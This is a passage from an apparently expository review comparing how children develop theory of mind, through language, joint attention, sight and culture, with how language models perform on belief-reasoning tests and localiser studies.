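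This would explain why deaf children with late access to language fall behind, while adults who lose grammar can still pass theory of mind tests. It also fits the first Nicaraguan signers, who improved on false-belief tasks as their language developed in adulthood. But the difference between the deaf children and the aphasic adults may come from conversation rather than grammar, because late signers also miss years of conversation that the aphasic patients had already had. *Mind over grammar* (Siegal and colleagues, 2001) argues from both groups that adults can reason about minds without explicit knowledge of grammar, and that deaf children can have this knowledge and still struggle to reason about minds.

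The language exposure hypothesis is about how children acquire theory of mind, so the aphasia cases do not count against it. A child could learn about beliefs from what people say and later reason about them without words. For the same reason, the separation of the language and theory of mind networks in adults is not evidence that text lacks the information a language model would need.

### Formal and functional competence in models

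*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2023) applies the separation of language and thought to language models. It distinguishes *formal* linguistic competence (knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language) from *functional* linguistic competence (the ability to understand and use language in the world). A model completing "John thinks the book is in the" needs formal competence to expect a noun and functional competence to choose between "box" and "basket", because that choice depends on what John saw.

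Mahowald and colleagues found the models of the time surprisingly good at formal competence but unreliable at functional competence. This difference explains why fluent text is poor evidence of theory of mind. Olmo2 7B, for example, had learned much of English grammar long before it scored above chance on false-belief tasks. Their assessment of functional competence is now dated because leading models have improved a great deal, but the distinction is still useful.

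They also suggest that a model may need separate mechanisms for the two in order to use language as people do. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate mechanisms in the adult brain do not imply that language and thought develop separately in a child.

A single network trained on text might still handle both language and theory of mind, even though the brain separates them. The brain is also one connected network in which different parts do different work, and training could produce a similar division inside a model. A model could also use the same parts for both, because nothing requires it to be organised like a brain. Training rewards a language model for predicting anything that affects the next word, including what characters believe, so the model is not an artificial version of the brain's language network alone.

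*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) looked for separate formal and functional mechanisms by identifying circuits, the smallest parts of a model that can perform a given task. Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with circuits for functional tasks, but circuits for different formal tasks also overlapped little with each other. The models therefore did not have a single language system like the one researchers describe in the brain.

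### Localisers applied to models

Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues applied functional localisation to 18 models in *The LLM Language Network* (2025). They compared how strongly each unit, meaning one number in a layer's output, activated for sentences and for lists of non-words, and selected the units with the largest difference. They then switched those units off, which is equivalent to a lesion except that researchers can choose exactly what to damage. The models became much worse at language tasks, whereas switching off the same number of random units did far less harm.

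Researchers looked for theory-of-mind units in language models by contrasting false beliefs with false photographs. The results varied considerably between models, and only some had units that seemed specialised for social reasoning. The evidence for a separate theory-of-mind system is therefore much less consistent than the evidence for language units.

To show that selected units are specialised for theory of mind, researchers need to test whether switching them off harms theory-of-mind performance more than switching off other units does. Selection alone cannot show this. A model with 32 layers of 4,096 units has 131,072 in total, so choosing the top 1% always gives about 1,310 units, even if none of them has anything to do with beliefs. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) ran this test and found that switching off units chosen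 with a mathematics localiser often harmed theory-of-mind performance more than switching off those chosen with the theory-of-mind localiser. Switching off units that responded weakly also sometimes did more harm than switching off those that responded strongly.

*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) builds on AlKhamissi's method to test whether models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. It reports evidence that the two are functionally integrated. Earlier imaging research suggests that people also use their theory-of-mind network for pragmatics.

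The linguistic differences that Shain and colleagues found between the two kinds of story could also mislead researchers who study language models. A unit may respond to false-belief stories just because they contain more words such as "thinks". Studies of people can avoid this problem by using silent films, but a model that reads only text can't watch them. Researchers could write both kinds of story without mental-state verbs, match their grammar, and check whether the same units still respond.

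## Joint attention, sight and social interaction

The adults with aphasia had talked with people for decades before their strokes, and as infants they had shared attention with others before they could speak. Joint attention occurs when, for example, a baby looks from a dog to her father's face, he looks back, and each can tell that the other has noticed the dog. It is not enough that both happen to look at the dog. Many psychologists think that children's understanding of minds grows out of such moments, which a model trained only on text has never had.

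### How joint attention develops

Malinda Carpenter, Katherine Nagell and Michael Tomasello followed 24 infants from 9 to 15 months. Most of them first checked an adult's face while playing with an object, then began to follow the adult's gaze and pointing, and later began to direct the adult's attention.

Infants can start out following head turns rather than gaze. In 2005, Rechele Brooks and Andrew Meltzoff had an adult, with eyes either open or closed, turn towards an object. Nine-month-olds followed the turn equally often whether the adult's eyes were open or closed. Infants of 10 and 11 months followed it more often when the eyes were open, so they had begun to treat the eyes as important.

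Infants point from around their first birthday. Sometimes they are requesting something, but they also point at things they are not asking for, such as a passing aeroplane. Ulf Liszkowski and colleagues found in 2004 that 12-month-olds pointed on more occasions when an adult responded by looking back and forth between them and the event and talking about it than when she looked only at the event or only at them. They apparently wanted her to attend to the event with them.

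Infants also use joint attention to keep track of what someone has experienced. In 2003, Tomasello and Katharina Haberl had an adult and an infant play with two toys together. The adult then left while the infant played with a third. When she came back, she looked at all three toys, exclaimed excitedly and asked the infant to give "it" to her. Infants of 12 and 18 months tended to choose the toy that was new to her.

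### Precursor or early sign

Baron-Cohen proposed that infants have a shared-attention mechanism, which combines what the infant sees and what someone else sees into a single representation, such as "Dad sees that I see the dog". A later mechanism for handling beliefs builds on it. The psychologist Peter Hobson emphasised attitudes instead. *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children* describes his view that joint attention lets a child understand another person's attitude towards an object. If her father backs away from a dog that she finds delightful, she can discover that the dog means something different to him.

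Tomasello's account starts from shared intentionality, the ability and motivation to share goals and attention with others. In his view, apes understand much of what others see and want but lack this motivation. He argues that children learn about false beliefs by coordinating their perspective with other people's, first in joint attention and later in conversation. Joint attention comes first because two people can only disagree about something if they are both attending to it.

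Longitudinal studies support a connection between joint attention and later theory of mind. Tony Charman and colleagues found that joint attention at 20 months was associated with theory of mind at 44 months, though in only 13 children. In a later study, Brooks and Meltzoff found that infants who followed gaze more at ten and a half months used more mental-state words at two and a half years. Children who used more of these words at two and a half did better on theory-of-mind tasks at four and a half. Both links remained after the researchers accounted for general language ability and the mothers' education.

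These results fit the idea that following gaze helps children learn words for mental states, which then help them understand minds. But an infant who is unusually interested in people might follow gaze more, learn these words sooner and understand beliefs earlier, without any of these causing the next. The reduced joint attention of many autistic children raises the same problem. Blindness is a better test of cause, because blind children can't follow gaze however interested they are in people.

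### Blind children

Children born blind develop joint attention later than sighted children, according to the review *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*. As infants they start fewer interactions, and they sometimes freeze when someone touches or speaks to them. Their parents often compensate by stating their own feelings and intentions more explicitly. A blind child can share attention through touch and sound, for example by holding a toy that her father is talking about.

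Early studies suggested a delay of at least four years in blind children's understanding of false beliefs. Minter, Hobson and Bishop reported in 1998 that 47% of blind children with an average age of almost eight passed a false-belief test. In *Factors influencing the development of a theory of mind in blind children* (2000), Candida Peterson and two colleagues gave four false-belief tests to 23 children with severe visual impairment or total blindness, in groups aged about 6, 8 and 12. Only 14% of the youngest group passed.

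Brambring and Asbrock (2010), in *Validity of False Belief Tasks in Blind Children*, suspected that the tests caused part of this delay by requiring visual experience. A sighted child recognises a tube of sweets at a glance and has often seen people fooled by appearances. Brambring and Asbrock therefore used tasks based on touch and hearing. In one, the child hears a familiar song with an unexpected ending, then has to say what a friend who hears only the beginning will expect. Sighted children reliably passed such tasks at 5.1 years and blind children at 6.7, a delay of about a year and a half. The study compared 45 blind and 37 sighted children, many more than in earlier studies.

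Some later studies found no delay. *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment* reports no delay on suitable verbal tasks, but many of the children were old enough to have caught up. *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* cites evidence that the delays mainly affect children whose blindness has a neural cause, while children with a problem only in the eyes do as well as sighted children. If so, brain damage may explain some of the delay that earlier researchers attributed to lack of sight.

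However, *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found lower false-belief scores in 23 totally blind children aged 7 to 10 than in 60 sighted children. The gap's size depended on the children's verbal ability. *Neural correlates of theory of mind reasoning in congenitally blind children* (Richardson, Saxe and Bedny, 2023) tested 12 children whose blindness came from the eye or optic nerve. The blind children answered 70% of questions about stories correctly, compared with 80% for 21 sighted children. This difference was barely significant and disappeared when the researchers included three sighted children outside the age range. The groups did not differ significantly on questions about false beliefs or about what characters saw.

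Blind parents cannot follow their sighted children's gaze. Wysocka, Haman and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of mind and executive functions in sighted children of blind parents*, found no difference in theory of mind between these children and children of sighted parents. Other adults can give children of blind parents some practice in sharing gaze, so the result shows only that they do not need that practice from both parents.

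These studies suggest that blindness delays false-belief understanding by at most a year or two, and that the delay depends on the cause of blindness and the child's language. Following gaze may help children develop theory of mind, but it is not necessary.

### Blind adults reasoning about sight

Blind people also reason about sight, which they have never experienced. Even young blind children know that sighted people can see objects at a distance but not in the dark, and blind adults know how "peer", "gaze" and "gawk" differ. Some researchers have suggested that blind people only repeat the words sighted people use, without fully understanding them, and critics say much the same about language models.

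Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009), in *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases of Theory of Mind*, scanned the brains of sighted and congenitally blind adults as they listened to stories about beliefs, photographs and bodily sensations. In both groups, the same regions, including the temporo-parietal junctions and the medial prefrontal cortex, responded most to the stories about beliefs. These regions responded equally strongly whether a character learned something by seeing or by hearing. Scientific American's *A Blind Person Understands The Way A Sighted Friend “Sees” The World* illustrates this contrast with Gladys, who either sees a note on her door or hears a telephone message.

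An equal average response could hide a difference, because some cells might respond to stories about seeing and others to stories about hearing. Koster-Hale, Bedny and Saxe (2014), in *Thinking about seeing*, therefore analysed the same scans again:

1. They divided each person's scans into two halves and recorded the pattern of stronger and weaker responses across a region, separately for each kind of story.
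2. They measured how closely the patterns for the same kind of story matched between the two halves.
3. They did the same for different kinds of story, comparing seeing in one half with hearing in the other.

If patterns for the same kind match better than those for different kinds, the region distinguishes seeing from hearing. In the right temporo-parietal junction, the average match on a transformed correlation scale was 1.1 for the same kind and 0.95 for different kinds in sighted adults, and 1.1 and 0.93 in blind adults. A whole-brain search in both groups combined found the distinction only in this region.

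This is evidence against a strict simulation account, in which people understand seeing by recreating their own experience of it. It also makes it less likely that blind people are only repeating words. But the analysis of this region included eight blind adults, too few to show that the two groups represent seeing in the same way. In Richardson and colleagues' study, theory-of-mind regions responded more weakly in blind children than in sighted children, and the responses differed less between kinds of story. The adult pattern may therefore take longer to develop without sight.

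Koster-Hale and colleagues suggest that blind children learn about sight partly from remarks such as "I see your toy on the top shelf!" They can also notice that other people react to things nobody has touched. A text-only model could learn from such remarks too, but it could learn about the reactions only from descriptions. According to MIT News, the 2009 results leave open whether the brain regions used for theory of mind depend on genes or on experience other than sight, such as language.

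### Losing sight and interaction together

The blind people in these studies lacked sight but still had conversation, touch and company. A base model lacks sight and interaction, and no human group shows the effect of lacking both.

If children can learn that people have different perspectives either by watching them or by talking with them, losing one of these may do little harm, and losing both may do much more harm than the two separate effects added together. Blind people can still talk with others, so their results are good evidence that sight is unnecessary but weak evidence that text alone is enough.

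Some base language models became sensitive to what characters know without taking part in joint attention, so a learner does not need joint attention for that limited ability. A learner may still need it to match human performance or to acquire a concept of belief that it can apply to any character.

### Post-training as a substitute for interaction

In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) proposed that post-training might replace some of the missing interaction. They had compared 73 children with 11 models, four of them base models and seven with some form of instruction training. The 37 children aged seven and eight took the first three tests below, and the 36 aged nine and ten took the last one.

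| Test | Base models | Instruction-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Sally–Anne, first-order | Three of the four did better than the children | Most did better |
| Sally–Anne, second-order | At or below the children's level | Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better |
| Strange Stories, about lies, jokes and sarcasm | Below the children on most stories, but mostly above them on the hardest | Several large models matched or beat the children |
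| Imposing Memory, about beliefs within beliefs | All did worse | Almost all did worse, but GPT-4 did better on the more complex questions |

Averaged over all the tests, no base model scored as well as the children, but the largest instruction-trained models scored higher. Van Duijn and colleagues compare instruction training to growing up among people who reward cooperative communication. Adults respond better to a child who considers what they know and want. Human raters similarly prefer answers that suit the person asking, which could teach a model to consider that person's perspective.

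The comparison with children makes the models look better than they are. The younger children scored only 0.45 out of 1 on the first-order Sally–Anne test, probably because they had to read the story on a screen, type their answer and explain it. Even GPT-4 scored lower than these children on second-order stories that the researchers wrote from scratch.

The results do not isolate the effect of feedback either, because the most successful models were also among the largest. The base version of GPT-3 outperformed the children on first-order Sally–Anne, while the instruction-trained version of the same size did badly. The proposal predicts the opposite, but the difference may be due to the test format, since the base version completed sentences and the instruction-trained version answered open questions.

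The 2026 tests support the proposal only weakly, because post-training had mixed effects on false-belief passages and the best base model did about as well as its post-trained versions. Post-training may mainly help models answer questions in the expected form, as van Duijn and colleagues also suggest.

Post-training is also a limited kind of interaction, because a model that learns from answers someone has already ranked is not taking part in a conversation. A child can see at once that her father has misunderstood her and try again. To test the proposal, researchers could train two copies of a base model on the same conversations, rewarding one for answers that suit what the listener knows and the other only for factual accuracy. If the proposal is right, the first copy should do better on new stories about belief.

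### Following gaze in images

Vision-language models take images as well as text, so they can be tested on whether they can tell where a person is looking. In *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) photographed a person sitting at a table and looking at one of two to four objects, then asked models which object it was. In a first round, 94 of 111 models did no better than chance. The table shows later results for photos in which the person turned his head naturally. The human figures come from an earlier set of similar difficulty.

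| Who answered | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| GazeLLE, a specialised gaze model | 78% | 67% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

In other photos, the person faced one object but looked at another. When there were more than two objects, GPT-5.2 chose the object he was facing more often than the one he was looking at. This resembles the behavior of the nine-month-olds who followed a head turn even when the adult's eyes were closed. Sharper images did not help GPT-5.2. Training GazeLLE on some of the photos raised its accuracy when head and eyes disagreed from 16% to 34%, which suggests that a lack of suitable training images is part of the problem.

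The main photos show only one man, and the researchers asked models to answer without written reasoning, so the results may understate what models can do. But *Eyes on VLM* (2026) also found that vision-language models were far worse than specialised models at locating what a person is looking at. The gap was much smaller for social gaze, which includes judging whether two people are looking at each other. Other cues, such as how people are standing, may help them judge this.

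### Which precursors text can replace

A language model can learn from text much of what sight teaches people about minds. Text describes what people see, what they miss and how they act as a result, and blind people show that a learner can understand a good deal of this without sight. However, a model cannot learn from text how to tell where someone is looking from their eyes. That skill matters for a robot or a video assistant, but a model does not need it to follow a story that says what a character saw.

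None of these studies tests whether a model can take part in joint attention. Following a gaze in a photograph is only part of it, because the person in the picture is not aware of the model. A text conversation is closer to joint attention because user and model can both refer to the same document, and each can know that the other has read it. Researchers could adapt Tomasello and Haberl's experiment by having a model work through two files with a user and then open a third alone. If the user later sees all three and writes "Oh, that's new! Can you summarise it?", the model should choose the third.

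The motivation to share attention would be harder to test. A 12-month-old points at an aeroplane without being asked. A chatbot might also bring up something interesting unprompted, but this would be weak evidence of a similar motivation because its developers may have rewarded that behaviour.

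## The order in which mental concepts are acquired, and how it varies across cultures

Children can point things out to others at about age one, but they are about four before they can pass a false-belief task, such as saying where Sally will look for a marble that was moved while she was away. In between, they learn several simpler things about minds. In 2004 Henry Wellman and David Liu arranged five theory-of-mind abilities in a scale, so that researchers could measure how far a child has progressed instead of only whether she passes a false-belief task.

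### Five steps

Wellman and Liu used drawings and toy figures for all five tasks and kept the wording and scoring as similar as they could, so that differences in difficulty would come mainly from the concepts. They tested 75 children aged about three to six.

| Step | Situation | Question | Children who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse desires | The child prefers biscuits, but Mr Jones likes carrots best | Which snack will Mr Jones choose? | 95% |
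| Diverse beliefs | The child guesses that a cat is in the bushes, but Linda thinks it is in the garage | Where will Linda look? | 84% |
| Knowledge access | The child finds a toy dog in a drawer that Polly has never looked into | Does Polly know what is in the drawer? | 73% |
| False belief | The child finds a toy pig in a box for plasters, which Peter has not opened | What does Peter think is in the box? | 59% |
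| Hidden emotion | Other children laugh at a joke about Matt, who does not want them to see how he feels | How does Matt really feel, and how does he try to look? | 32% |

Two of the tasks are about belief, but only Peter's story requires the child to treat a belief as wrong. Nobody in Linda's story knows where the cat is, so the child can accept Linda's view as another guess. The experimenter also tells the child what Linda thinks, but the child has to work out what Peter thinks. Some children may pass the diverse-beliefs task just by connecting "Linda thinks it is in the garage" with the garage. This might explain why children pass that task before the knowledge-access task, even though Jonathan Phillips and colleagues argue that children understand knowledge before belief.

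Children's everyday speech shows part of the same order. According to *Measurement of Cognition for the National Children's Study*, two- and three-year-olds often talk about what people want or like but rarely about what they believe, and words such as "think" and "know" become common at four or five. Researchers have found this pattern in American, Chinese and Spanish-speaking children and in deaf children who sign.

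### How Guttman scaling tests an order

Average scores cannot show that individual children follow the order. Guttman scaling, named after the sociologist Louis Guttman, therefore looks at each child's pattern of passes and failures. If the order holds, a child who passes one task should also pass every easier one. Here are four invented children:

| Child | Diverse desires | Diverse beliefs | Knowledge access | False belief | Hidden emotion | Fits the order? |
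|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Yes |
| Ben | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Yes |
| Cleo | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Yes |
| Dan | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | No |

Changing one of Dan's results would make his pattern fit, so the table contains one error in 20 results. The usual measure of fit is the coefficient of reproducibility:

1 − errors / (children × tasks) = 1 − 1/20 = 0.95

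Researchers normally want a value of at least 0.90.

Five tasks allow 32 patterns of passes and failures, and only six fit the order. In Wellman and Liu's study, 60 of the 75 children (80%) fit one of those six. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the tasks differ so much in difficulty that the pass rates above would put about 58% of children in one of the six patterns even if passing one task had nothing to do with passing another. Older children also tend to do better on every task, which raises the expected figure further.

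Guttman scaling can therefore show that tasks have a stable order of difficulty, but not that a child needs one step to reach the next. De Villiers and de Villiers describe the sequence as generally accepted, but note that nobody knows whether each stage is causally necessary for the next.

A single test session also cannot show whether a child moves through the steps in this order as she grows. In 2011, Wellman, Fuxi Fang and Candida Peterson retested 92 children over time, some American, some Chinese and some deaf. Individual children progressed in the order that single sessions had suggested for their group.

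### Deaf and autistic children

In 2005, Peterson, Wellman and Liu gave the scale to 145 deaf, autistic and typically developing children. Native signers moved through it as quickly as hearing children. Late signers acquired the concepts in the same order, but years later. Peterson, Wellman and Slaughter, in *The Mind Behind the Message* (2012), cite later evidence that many deaf children of hearing parents pass the false-belief and hidden-emotion tasks between the ages of 10 and 12.

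The autistic children in the 2005 study were about as delayed as the late signers. According to the abstract reprinted in Nursery World's *Steps in theory-of-mind development for children with deafness or autism*, all the groups followed the same sequence up to a point, after which the autistic children diverged. They tended to pass the hidden-emotion task before the false-belief task. Delay alone does not explain this reversal, because the late signers kept the usual order.

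In 2012, Peterson and colleagues studied 184 Australian children, including 31 late signers, 44 autistic children and 41 children with Asperger syndrome, then a separate diagnosis. The autistic children again acquired the concepts in their own order. Typically developing children were ahead of the other three groups even after the researchers accounted for age and language ability.

The 2012 study also added sarcasm as a sixth step, which was the hardest for every group. Peterson and colleagues chose it partly because of an earlier experiment in which someone misses an easy kick and is told, "You're a GREAT scorer". Five-year-olds often took the remark literally. Many seven-year-olds knew it was untrue but missed the speaker's attitude, and only 25% of nine-year-olds fully understood that the speaker was teasing or being sarcastic. Children therefore still have more to learn about minds after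 they pass the false-belief task.

### Knowledge before differing beliefs

The order also varies between typically developing children in different countries. In 2006, Wellman and colleagues compared 140 children in Beijing with 135 in the United States and Australia. The Chinese children found knowledge access easier than diverse beliefs, while the American and Australian children found it harder. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports the same reversal in Japan and Singapore.

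In 2011, Ameneh Shahaeian and colleagues compared 58 Iranian and 77 Australian children aged three to six. The two groups had mastered about the same number of steps in theory of mind overall, but the Iranian children had learned two of the steps in a different order.

| Children | Order, from easiest to hardest | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing children in the US and Australia | Desires, beliefs, knowledge, false belief, hidden emotion | Mostly ages three to six |
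| Late signers in Australia | The same | Years later |
| Autistic children in Australia | Desires, beliefs, knowledge, hidden emotion, false belief | Years later |
| Children in China and Iran | Desires, knowledge, beliefs, false belief, hidden emotion | Similar to Western children |

Wellman's encyclopedia entry attributes the Chinese order to what adults value and talk about. Chinese tradition since Confucius has emphasised knowledge that everyone should share, and Chinese parents talk to their children more about knowing, while American parents talk more about thinking. American culture treats differences of opinion as normal and even as a right. Shahaeian and colleagues gave a similar explanation for Iran, where families encourage children to acquire knowledge, respect their elders and avoid disputes.

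The Iranian results strengthen this explanation, because Iran has no Confucian tradition and its people don't speak Chinese. The Mandarin recordings described earlier also fit it, since *zhidao* ("know") introduced a clause about three times as often as *juede* ("feel" or "think"). But these countries differ from the United States and Australia in many other ways. A stronger test would measure how each family talks about knowledge and opinions, and check whether that predicts which of the two tasks its children pass first.

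The reversal is harder to explain if theory of mind simply matures, because maturation should produce the same order everywhere. Defenders of the modular account could reply that every child has both concepts and that culture affects only how easily the child uses them in a test, which would fit Leslie's view of false-belief errors. Still, the simplest reading is that children learn earlier about the parts of mental life that adults around them emphasise, as the cultural account predicts.

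### How much the age differs

Culture affects both the order in which children acquire mental concepts and the age at which they pass the false-belief task. In 2008, David Liu and colleagues combined 196 conditions from Chinese studies with 155 from North American ones. Scores rose with age in a similar way everywhere, but children in some places typically began to pass two years or more later than children in others. Children in Hong Kong passed later than those in mainland China, so a shared Chinese culture does not determine the age. The Beijing preschoolers showed that good executive function does not guarantee early success either.

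Tara Callaghan and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in 2005. They tested 267 children in Canada, India, Peru, Samoa and Thailand with a game in which the child helps move a hidden toy while an adult is out of the room. In all five countries, most three-year-olds failed and most five-year-olds passed. The researchers concluded that children everywhere start to pass at about the same age.

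Andreas Mayer and Birgit Träuble then tested more than 300 children in Samoa in 2013. Most did not pass a change-of-location task until about the age of eight, and around a third of those aged 10 to 13 still failed. This result differs greatly from Callaghan's in the same country. Mayer and Träuble tested many more Samoan children across a much wider range of ages, so their estimate of the typical age is probably better. But neither study shows how much of the delay comes from the test. Experimenters constantly ask questions to which they already know the answer, and ethnographers report that Samoan adults seldom do this with young children.

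### The doctrine that other minds are opaque

Mayer and Träuble connected the late passing with a belief that anthropologists have reported from several Pacific societies, including Samoa. People there say that it is impossible, or extremely hard, to know what is in another person's mind. Joel Robbins and Alan Rumsey called this the opacity of other minds in their 2008 introduction to a collection of studies about it. Someone who holds this view may decline to guess why a neighbour stayed at home, even if the reason seems obvious to a visitor.

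Anthropologists disagree about whether the doctrine that other people's minds cannot be known limits how people think or only what they say. Rupert Stasch, writing about the Korowai of Indonesian New Guinea, argued that statements of this kind are about authority. On his account, a person who says "I don't know his thoughts" means that it is not her place to speak for him, though she may privately have a clear opinion. People in societies with this doctrine also deceive each other and suspect each other of deceit, which would be difficult if they never considered what others believe.

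The psychologist Angeline Lillard had argued more broadly in 1998 that developmental psychologists mistook the European-American account of the mind for a universal one. She collected evidence that people in many cultures explain behaviour less by individual mental states and more by situations, social roles or spirits. Wellman replied that such accounts can differ greatly in detail but share a basic framework, in which people act on what they want and believe. The scale partly supports both views, since children in China and Iran reverse two steps but eventually pass the same five.

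If the doctrine affected only what people say, Samoan children should do well when nobody asks them to talk about minds. In a change-of-location task, the experimenter asks where someone will look without mentioning thoughts, so a rule of politeness should hardly stop a child from answering. In 2013, Clark Barrett and colleagues used methods that depend even less on talk, measuring looking and other spontaneous responses. Toddlers in rural communities in China, Ecuador and Fiji performed much like Western toddlers. Anthropologists have reported the opacity doctrine in Fiji too, so this result suggests that the doctrine does not prevent early sensitivity to beliefs. But other researchers have often failed to replicate results from this kind of measure.

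The doctrine could also limit how people think about other minds by limiting how they talk about them. If children learn about beliefs partly from what adults say about them, a community that avoids such remarks gives its children less to learn from. Those children would understand false beliefs later, even though all the adults understand them. The evidence from late signers makes this plausible. Researchers could test it by comparing Samoan families that differ in how much they talk about other people's reasons.

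### Whether tasks get harder for models in the human order

A language model does not have to learn about minds in the order that children do. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue et al., 2026) compared 22 models on 8,513 multiple-choice questions covering 46 kinds of task, mostly taken from psychology. The newest models, from late 2025, averaged above 80%. *CogToM* also selected six tasks that children master at different ages and arranged them from earliest to latest.

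The first of the six tasks, in developmental order, was a text version of the "yummy-yucky" task. In the original experiment by Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik, an adult shows disgust at crackers and delight at raw broccoli, then asks the child for some food. Children of 18 months tend to give her broccoli, even though they prefer crackers. The last task was about hidden emotions. Qwen-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, scored 5%, 28%, 52%, 40%, 68% and 71% on the six tasks in that order, so it did best on those that children find hardest.

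Qwen's score of 5% is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it was consistently choosing a wrong answer, perhaps the food that most people like. The much stronger GPT-5.1 still had a weakness in the middle of the sequence. It scored 96% on hidden emotions but only 62% on the "See-Know" task, which tests whether a model can judge if someone who has not perceived something can know about it. This task is similar to the knowledge-access step on Wellman and Liu's scale.

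Tong and colleagues compare this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that abilities that come easily to small children can be hard for machines, while apparently advanced ones are easy. They conclude that models probably achieve a "simulated" theory of mind by matching patterns in language. The reversed order is good evidence that models and children find different things difficult, but it does not establish that the models' theory of mind is simulated. Chinese, Iranian and autistic children also depart from the Western order, and that alone is not a reason to think their understanding is simulated.

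A simpler explanation is that models first learn what text describes most often. Novelists often write that a character smiled to hide her disappointment. Writers rarely explain that someone who did not look in a drawer does not know what is in it, because readers already understand this. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a related result for the altered story in which the bag of popcorn is transparent. Models made fewer errors when the researchers explicitly stated what the character could see. At least part of the difficulty was therefore in recognizing that the character could see through the bag, rather than in reasoning about belief.

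There are also several reasons for caution about the benchmark itself:

- **No written reasoning.** Tong and colleagues told models to give only the letter of their answer. Ackerman found that models keep track of knowledge much better when they can reason in writing, so 62% may understate what GPT-5.1 can do.
- **Unmatched tasks.** Wellman and Liu made their five tasks as alike as possible. The six tasks in CogToM come from different experiments, and no children took the text versions. A task that toddlers pass with real food may become harder when someone turns it into a paragraph with four options.
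- **Questions written by a model.** GPT-5.1 wrote most of the new stories and a first answer to each question. People then checked both and corrected or removed faulty questions. A model may still find it easier to answer questions in its own style.
- **Few distinct scenes.** Models did worst on perception tasks, with a median of about 20%. One of the two tasks in that category had 300 questions built from only five layouts, with different objects substituted. A model that misread one layout could make the same mistake dozens of times.

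These problems don't easily explain why GPT-5.1 did so much worse on See-Know than on hidden emotions, since the same instructions applied to both. But they make it unsafe to infer a precise order from the six scores.

Checkpoints saved during training allow a closer comparison with child development, because researchers can follow one model over time. In the best example so far, Olmo2 learned to track the scene before it learned to track beliefs, but one would expect that order in almost any learner that works out beliefs from events. The order of knowledge access and diverse beliefs would be more informative, because children can acquire either one first. Researchers could give Olmo2 matched text versions of all five steps at each checkpoint, then see whether training text with more talk about knowing makes knowledge access appear earlier.

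### Why "performs like a six-year-old" misleads

Some researchers have summarised a model's ability as an age, most famously Michal Kosinski in a 2024 study. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks, so that models were less likely to have seen them in training. Each task had eight stories, including true-belief versions, and a model had to answer correctly on all eight. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds did in past studies. Keller and Eisenmann repeat the comparison in their 2026 review.

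The age at which children match GPT-4 depends heavily on how one scores the answers. Solving one of Kosinski's tasks requires getting eight stories right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each story right 96.5% of the time would solve about 75% of the tasks, while a child who gets 75% of single stories right would solve only about 10% (0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10). Studies of children do not normally require eight correct answers in a row, so the comparison held GPT-4 to a stricter standard than the children. The age also depends on which studies one uses. On the line that Wellman and colleagues fitted in their 2001 meta-analysis, 75% corresponds to four years and eight months.

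Better scoring would not solve the main problem, which is that GPT-5.1 does not follow the order in which children pass the tasks. Saying that a delayed nine-year-old performs like a four-year-old on this scale is informative because the steps come in a fairly stable order, so the child's score can be used to predict which tasks she passes. The prediction is already less reliable for autistic children, who usually reach a score of four by passing a different set of tasks from other children. It fails badly for GPT-5.1, whose score on hidden emotions would suggest a child well into primary school but whose score on See-Know would suggest a preschooler.

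Describing a language model by an age also leads readers to assume things that nobody has tested. A parent who hears "six-year-old" expects a child who remembers yesterday's quarrel, notices when a friend is sad and cannot yet follow most sarcasm. GPT-4's score on 40 false-belief tasks provides no evidence about any of this. Separate scores for each ability are harder to remember, but they do not lead readers to make such assumptions.

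### Whose minds the text describes

If culture affects which mental concepts children learn first, the culture behind a model's training text may matter too. In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan pointed out that psychologists drew most of their conclusions about "people" from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, which they called WEIRD and which are unusual in many ways. Training text has a similar bias. About 93% of the words in GPT-3's training data were English, and people in rich countries write far more of the internet's text than Korowai speakers do.

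In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues gave GPT questions from the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as trust, religion and family, and compared its answers with those of people in 65 countries. The greater a country's cultural distance from the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people (r = −0.70). When given three things, GPT usually paired the two from the same category, as people in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies tend to do, whereas people in many other societies more often pair things that are used together.

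Later studies found that the bias persists but depends on the prompt. Yan Tao and colleagues (2024) found that five versions of GPT, up to GPT-4o, all gave answers closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the newer models to answer as a person from a particular country brought their answers closer to those of people there in most cases. Jackson Lu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT's answers put more weight on relationships and context when it was asked the same questions in Chinese rather than English.

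These studies measured values and styles of thinking, so they are only indirect evidence about theory of mind. A model could reproduce American views on religion and still correctly track what an Iranian character has seen. The bias is more likely to matter where cultures disagree about how to explain a person's behavior, such as whether a guest refused food because she was not hungry or because accepting at once would have been rude.

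### Translating a test and testing another folk psychology

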